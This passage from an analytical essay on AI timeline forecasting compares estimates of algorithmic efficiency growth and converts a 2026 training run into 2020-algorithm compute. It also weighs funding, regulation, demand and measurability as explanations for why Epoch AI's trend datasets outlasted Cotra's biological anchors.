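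The answer depends heavily on *a*. Suppose scores rise 10 points a year while training compute grows 5x, or 0.7 OOM. If each OOM adds 10 points, compute accounts for 7 of the points gained, and the remaining 3 are equivalent to 0.3 OOM, so efficiency doubles each year. If each OOM adds only 5 points, compute accounts for 3.5, and the remaining 6.5 are equivalent to 1.3 OOM, so efficiency grows 20x a year. Data can separate these cases only if some models are new but small, or old but large. The newest models have usually been among the largest, so the cases are hard to tell apart.

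The table gives some of the estimates in Ho's review. The earliest is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). The next three are from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale so that researchers can compare models that have no tests in common. The last is from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

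| Study | Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly a statistical fit | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Main statistical fit | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Alternative regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Direct observation | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical fit | 3x | 2x to 40x |

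The same 2025 study gives 6x, 10x and 20x depending on the method, so better data alone would not remove the disagreement.

Parker Whitfill also objected to the 2024 fit, in what Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the best methods also use the most computation, the fit attributes the effect of their better methods to computation and underestimates yearly progress. If developers instead use extra computation to compensate for poor methods, the fit overestimates it. Whitfill argued that the true growth could be up to nine times slower. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth nine times slower than 3x a year is about 1.13x a year.

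Developers probably do differ in this way. According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he admitted the company cannot see their data.

Almost all of these estimates also mainly cover pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies publish little about how much computation they use in post-training, the later stage in which models learn to reason and follow instructions. One estimate puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10x on mathematics and science tests. That is a single jump, and there is too little public data to estimate how often such jumps occur.

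Ho still thinks that "several times per year" is well supported, because different approaches lead to that estimate. In one comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies growth of 2x to 5x a year. This is some of the better evidence, because comparing models with similar training compute takes little extrapolation. But it relies on a single test, which developers may have prepared their models for.

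### When the gain depends on scale

Both approaches usually assume that a new method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. As Ho explains, they compared a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in computation.

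If this relation held at every scale and developers increased training compute 5x a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by almost 2x a year, even if researchers invented nothing after the transformer. A fitted equation could count this growth as algorithmic progress, although the algorithms had not changed. Byrnes argues that this kind of effect explains most of Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months.

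Gundlach and colleagues' results, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, imply a total gain of more than 20,000x, or 2.23x a year. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and the later Chinchilla finding that developers should train smaller models on more data. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so a forecaster who measures progress from 2020 should leave out the gain from switching to transformers. An average rate that includes the years before 2020 may therefore be too high for converting modern models to 2020 algorithms.

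The extrapolation spans at least five orders of magnitude, since the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. The way an advantage grows with scale could change over that range. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test better data directly. They are good evidence that a single yearly rate can mislead, but they give little evidence of what the rate should be at the scale of current models.

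Scale dependence also links spending and algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra projected separately. If some efficiency gains appear only as training runs grow, a slowdown in spending would slow efficiency gains too. Whitfill and colleagues arrive at a similar link differently, using a model in which investment in computation also drives algorithmic progress. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is a reason not to overstate the link. Ho thinks better data explains that improvement more easily than scale dependence does.

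Companies can measure efficiency better than outsiders because they can train models at several sizes with both old and new methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how they do this, using invented numbers. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a gain of about 3x. If it instead tests the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match what the new ones achieve with 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5x.

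The difference is small over a single year, so Davidson thinks scale dependence distorts companies' own estimates much less than estimates that look back over many years. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how companies calculate their estimates. Those estimates also would not directly give the conversion Cotra's model needs, which requires knowing how 2020 methods perform at the scale of a 2026 training run. Multiplying six yearly gains together gives the same answer only if the gains do not depend on scale.

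### What counts as an algorithm

At 10x a year, almost six years of progress multiplies to a factor of nearly a million. Ho compares GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released that far apart, and finds it hard to believe that differences in their design could account for so much. Better training data is one possible explanation, since developers now filter text heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate more with other models.

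Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and well-chosen training settings, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He estimates a factor of 2 or 3 from designs that use only part of the model for each token, less than 1.5 from five smaller changes, and perhaps 2 from everything else, which multiply to 9 at the high end. These estimates are rough, because Byrnes has no experience of training language models and wrote the analysis quickly.

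Byrnes checks the account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600x in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6x of this, better learning algorithms for 5x, better use of the hardware for 2.5x and better data for 8x.

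These factors multiply to 600, but only the total comes from reported costs. The same comparison gives a growth rate of 2.5x a year counting everything, 1.9x without the hardware, and 1.26x for learning algorithms alone. A compute-based forecast should include better data in the efficiency rate, because better data lowers the computation a model needs. Byrnes's 30% is therefore too narrow for that use. But nanochat was trained on carefully chosen educational text and tested on reasoning and knowledge. Nobody knows whether better data would help as much with the abilities a transformative model needs.

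Some improvements can also enter a forecast twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore the rate to 60%. If the company reports this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, and a forecaster counts the new chips at 60% of capacity, the forecast includes the engineers' work in both compute and algorithmic progress. Byrnes suspects this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated algorithmic progress at 4x a year.

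Byrnes also warns that similar published rates don't necessarily support one another, because they may measure different things. Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and Amodei's 4x a year (a halving time of six months) are about training, but another study's 3x a year (seven and a half months) is about the cost of running a finished model. Byrnes thinks that cost fell mainly because developers distilled better large models into small ones.

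### A new measurement from inside the companies

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of trend in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which gives figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The figures are in log-perplexity, another name for the loss that Barnett and Besiroglu used to estimate the compute requirement. Lower values mean better predictions.

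In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models for METR. OpenAI had tested all of them on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times.

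The cause is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the old slope was unusually low and the new one is temporarily high. The average over the whole period, roughly twice the earlier rate, would then be a better guide to the future. Both slopes describe the data either way, but a forecaster who extends the second one assumes that the faster pace will last.

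The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

Even an accurate loss curve misses much of the improvement in models' capabilities. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the training stage that teaches models to solve science problems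 and write code.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies' models, a forecaster who tracked only loss would miss about half the progress.

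The data have a further limitation for compute-based forecasts, because loss can fall when a company uses more computation or better methods, and the curve alone does not separate the two effects. The curve is also evidence about how soon outsiders can notice a change in a trend, since OpenAI published the figures nine months after the break in February 2026.

### One 2026 model in 2020 terms

Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of that year's Claude models used. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 3x a year since 2020, matching that model with 2020 algorithms would take 3⁶, or 729, times as much compute, about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 10x a year, it would take 10³² FLOP. The table also includes the two ends of Ho's interval and compares each result with Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP.

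| Efficiency growth | Gain over six years | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Distance from 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 64 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 OOM below |
| 3x a year | 729 | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 OOM below |
| 10x a year | 1 million | 10³² | 1 OOM above |
| 50x a year | 16 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁶ | 5.2 OOM above |

The equivalent changes by 8.4 OOM from the top row to the bottom, while Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are only 7 OOM apart. By comparison, Nesov changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4 by a factor of four, or 0.6 OOM.

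The range is probably too wide for the whole period. Ho's interval describes the present rate, including post-training, and Ho was unsure how fast efficiency had improved before post-training became so important. Efficiency is unlikely to have grown 50x every year since 2020. Still, the difference between 3x and 10x is enough to change the conclusion, and published estimates support both.

Suppose the true requirement is 10³¹ FLOP and physical training compute grows 4x a year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, developers would reach the requirement about two years after this model. If it improves 10x a year, they would have passed the requirement more than half a year before this model.

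The assumed rate of efficiency improvement also changes what a forecaster can learn from the fact that the model did not transform the economy. In the earlier invented distribution with a median of 10³⁴ FLOP, this fact rules out about 10% of the probability if efficiency improves 3x a year and 31% if it improves 10x a year. A forecaster therefore has to choose a rate before estimating how much of the requirement developers have already covered.

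For some abilities, the conversion may be impossible. Byrnes lists changes that he does not think anyone can express as efficiency gains, such as training models to reason at length, use tools or work with images. If no amount of computation with 2020 methods could have produced one of these abilities, that ability has no finite equivalent in 2020 FLOP, and no growth rate fitted to past models can place it on Cotra's scale.

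## 2022 to 2026: competing explanations of why the datasets lasted

Forecasters and many other people kept using the trend datasets, but most forecasters stopped estimating the compute requirement from comparisons with the brain. These two developments may have separate causes. The obvious explanation is that trends can be measured, but there are at least four others: a growth rate can be used in a model with any compute threshold, people outside forecasting wanted the data, a funded organisation kept the data up to date, and tests of real AI models made comparisons with the brain less necessary.

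Nobody appears to have published a study comparing these explanations. Dates, budgets and statements of purpose are on record, but any causal explanation is an inference from them.

### The series in late 2026

Epoch AI's first dashboard, from 2023, covered six quantities. The headline figures on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard overlap with only some of them.

| Quantity | 2023 dashboard | November 2026 headline figures |
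|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | 5x a year |
| Hardware efficiency | Yes | 1.49x a year per dollar |
| Spending on training runs | Yes | Only in the accompanying text, 3.5x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Yes | No separate rate |
| Model size | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | No |
| Model capabilities | No | 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| AI chips sold | No | 2.5x a year in total computing power |
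| Data centres | No | Largest site equals 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips |

The oldest series is the database of AI models, which began as the dataset for Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 paper. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, an automated search for new releases runs every week, and staff generally add major models within two weeks. Epoch AI has since built other databases on who owns AI chips, which developers use them, how much memory and factory capacity the chips take up, and what AI companies earn. Most of the newer series describe physical equipment or companies instead of individual models.

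The newer data can show a change in the growth of compute before the change appears in any model. Training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the share of newly sold computing power needed for the largest run would double each year, unless developers trained for longer. A share of 1% would become 32% after five years. In an impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) gives a similar reason for tracking construction sites, saying they provide early signs of how fast capacity is growing and where it may run into limits.

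### Who uses the data

Some of the clearest evidence of use comes from forecasters. Lifland used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the recent rate of software progress for the AI Futures Project's model. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote that AI timelines are a key question for its grantmaking strategy and that Epoch AI's reports often supplied parameter values for its latest analysis of them. Epoch AI collected and selected both testimonials, so they show that these uses exist but not how common they are.

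The same report lists citations by the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency and the *Financial Times*. The KIRA Center, a German think tank, relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's compute strategy. The training-compute series also appears in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the venture capital firm BOND.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists clients including the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater, the EU AI Office and a British government department. But most of the contracts it lists are for benchmarks, model evaluations, consulting or single reports. The public can download the databases for free, so someone other than these clients and the public has to pay for most of the upkeep.

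### Did measurability decide what survived?

If the datasets lasted mainly because outsiders could measure what they tracked, Epoch AI should have moved towards whatever outsiders could still observe, and let a series lapse when observations became too patchy, even if people still wanted it. The cluster database is a good test. It tracked more than 500 clusters using news articles, company announcements and web searches, but as of March 2025 it covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now marks the database as deprecated and directs readers to the data centre database.

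That replacement uses satellite images and building permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that tracked sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A building that uses a gigawatt of power is much harder to hide than the size of a model. Companies' growing reluctance to disclose model size and training data may also explain why Epoch AI dropped both from its headline figures, but this is an inference, and Epoch AI may simply have wanted a shorter dashboard.

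A stronger version of the explanation is that forecasters keep the numbers they can measure and discard the others. The 10³⁶ FLOP figure that Davidson took from the biological anchors is evidence against this, because nobody had measured it and Crox was still using it as a starting point in 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, *GATE* also set its requirement by the anchors' method.

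Algorithmic efficiency also fits poorly with the strong version. The 2026 dashboard gives no headline rate for it and published estimates disagree widely, but a forecaster who works in effective compute still needs a value for it. Epoch AI also listed compute efficiency among the topics it planned to investigate in 2026, so it had not abandoned the question.

Measurability explains what Epoch AI collects better than it explains which numbers forecasters are willing to use. Even the measured series vary widely in precision. The models database labels each record by its uncertainty. A "confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30, in either direction. The true value for a speculative record could therefore lie anywhere in a range of about 3 OOM, but that is far narrower than the roughly 20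 OOM of Cotra's distribution, and many records together can still reveal a trend.

### A growth rate fits any model

A forecaster who expects transformative AI to need 10³⁰ FLOP and one who expects 10⁴⁰ can use the same figure for growth in training compute. If this is why the datasets lasted, we would expect forecasters to have kept the same growth rates when they changed the milestone or how they estimated the compute it requires.

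Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model had four parts. Three projected algorithmic progress, investment and hardware, and the fourth estimated the compute requirement from prediction error instead of from the brain. This change in how the requirement was estimated did not call for new data in the other three parts. By contrast, when Cotra chose an easier task for the AI in 2022, she had to revise the requirement itself.

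Epoch AI planned for this kind of reuse. Its 2022 launch statement, *Announcing Epoch*, describes two lines of work, one on trends in machine learning and the other on forecasting models. The trends would help Epoch choose the models' parameters, and the models would show which trends were most important to analyse. Tom Davidson advised the group, and one of its early publications was the visual guide to Cotra's report.

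But forecasters can also move a requirement from one model to another, as Davidson did with the anchors' figure. Reusability therefore does not explain why one half of the framework outlasted the other among forecasters.

This explanation accounts for more when it includes people outside forecasting. An electricity company planning for 2030 can use the growth rate of data centres without having a view on transformative AI, but a compute requirement is useful only to someone who wants to know when AI will reach it. Epoch AI's own plans moved in this direction. For 2026, it proposed an interactive model that would extend revenue and compute trends over the next few years, and did not mention a threshold for transformative AI in the proposal.

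### Laws, investors and journalists

Training compute became a legal threshold soon after researchers began to track it. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

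Both thresholds are below the lowest of Cotra's six medians, so regulators could apply them without estimating the requirement for transformative AI. But regulators do need to know how many models will exceed a threshold. At growth of 5x a year, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. As an example of work it might do, Epoch AI describes estimating how many developers a threshold would affect and pointing out that the threshold would have to rise to keep its scope limited.

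At least one feature of Epoch AI's models database fits the explanation that legal demand kept the data going. The database has a "large-scale" category for models above 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that Epoch AI notes some regulatory frameworks use. But the dates limit how much the laws can explain. Sevilla and colleagues published their dataset more than a year and a half before the US order. After the order was revoked in January 2025, Epoch AI spent the year expanding and raised 40% more money than in 2024.

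The thresholds also apply to the compute used for each model, which has become harder for outsiders to estimate. Nesov's earlier and later estimates for Claude Opus 4 fall on opposite sides of the old US threshold. Epoch AI has nevertheless put much of its recent effort into chips and data centres, which those laws do not cover.

That work fits other kinds of demand better. US export controls restrict chips by performance, so officials have reason to care how much computing power China has. A November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. The report's link to export controls is an inference from its subject. Commercial interest is better documented, since Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* advertises data-centre monitoring for clients and answers to their questions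 within 24 hours.

Epoch AI's descriptions of itself changed as its audience widened. Its *2022 impact report* opens by calling it a group that forecasts the development of transformative AI. *What is Epoch?* (2025) justifies the data work by its value for decisions about investment and governance, and *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's current statement of purpose, does not mention transformative AI. This is decent evidence that outside demand became a larger part of the reason for continuing the data work. It is weaker evidence that forecasting had stopped being a reason, given what Muehlhauser wrote about his organisation's use of the reports.

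Demand did not protect every series, either. The KIRA Center had found the cluster database useful for comparing Germany with the rest of the world. The replacement described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* would have been little help with that comparison, because at launch it covered 13 of the largest sites in the United States.

### Money and staff

Perhaps the datasets lasted because people were paid to maintain them. Epoch AI had 13 staff by the end of its first year and 21 working full-time by the end of 2025. Cotra's report was one person's draft, and although she revised her conclusions in 2022, no team was responsible for replacing old numbers or checking new evidence. With similar support, the anchors might have lasted too.

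Epoch AI's list of donations of at least $70,000 shows about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, around 95% of the total for donations with stated amounts. Almost half came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Another grant, of $2.74 million, was for a public data centre tracker. Customers seem to have paid for much less, since the donations listed for 2025 add up to about $10 million of the $10.3 million that Epoch AI reports raising from donors and collaborators that year.

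Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the first grant, of $1.96 million, under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2023 that the next large grant was partly meant to help forecast the development of advanced AI and its effects on the economy. So the datasets were not a rival project to Cotra's anchors report. The organisation where she wrote it also paid for most of the trend data, and wanted the data at least partly for the same kind of forecast. By January 2026 Cotra and Davidson both sat on Epoch AI's board.

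Upkeep matters for a series of this kind, because data on a measurable quantity can still go out of date. OpenAI measured the growth of training compute in 2018, but forecasters now rely on Epoch AI's figures, which are continually updated.

Funding cannot fully explain why the datasets lasted, though, because the data came before the grants. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers and, by its own account, became an organisation after the success of the 2022 paper. Having a usable dataset helped it attract the grants that then paid for the dataset's maintenance.

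Barnett and Besiroglu's 2023 attempt to estimate the requirement, developed at Epoch AI, also had the same institution and main funder behind it as the datasets. That year Open Philanthropy also gave Epoch AI $188,558 for "worldview investigations" about AI, a label broad enough to include such questions. Yet Epoch AI's 2026 list of datasets has entries for opinion polls and software vulnerabilities but none for the requirement, which suggests that the absence was not due to a lack of money.

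This case is ambiguous, because Besiroglu left in 2025 to start a company, and an estimate may lapse when its author leaves. But other founders of Epoch AI also left, and the datasets continued. Someone new can add the latest chip to a table by following written instructions. Someone who takes over an estimate of the requirement has to decide again how long a text a model must be able to write, or how far to lower an upper limit.

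The AI Futures Project is the closest example of sustained work on a threshold. Its forecasters have revised their dates and thresholds every few months since late 2025. They could do this because their newer units let them compare each new model with the threshold.

### Better evidence than the brain

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* most directly explains why a group of forecasters gave up the anchors. They wrote that by 2025, AI models' benchmark performance was better evidence about the required effective compute than comparisons with the brain. On this account, the anchors stood in for evidence that did not exist in 2020, when models could do too little useful work to extrapolate from.

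The forecasters thought brain comparisons had a surprisingly good track record, going back to Moravec and Kurzweil. The AI Futures Project still needed a requirement and still could not measure one, but it had found what it considered a better way to guess. Replacement therefore differs from the explanation that people dropped the requirement because nobody could measure it.

The timing fits reasonably well, because forecasters began using METR's time horizons within about a month of their publication in March 2025. But Barnett and Besiroglu had replaced the brain with prediction error as the basis for their forecast two years earlier, so dissatisfaction with the anchors predates the evidence that eventually replaced them.

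Public interest moved towards capabilities as well. The most visited page on Epoch AI's website in 2025 was the front page of its benchmark collection, not one of its compute databases. If capability measurements had made compute data unnecessary too, forecasters should have begun to stop using those databases. METR's simple extrapolation did not use them. But the AI Futures Project put training compute back into its model, alongside the benchmark that had replaced the brain as a reference point, partly because limits on chip production, investment or energy could slow AI progress.
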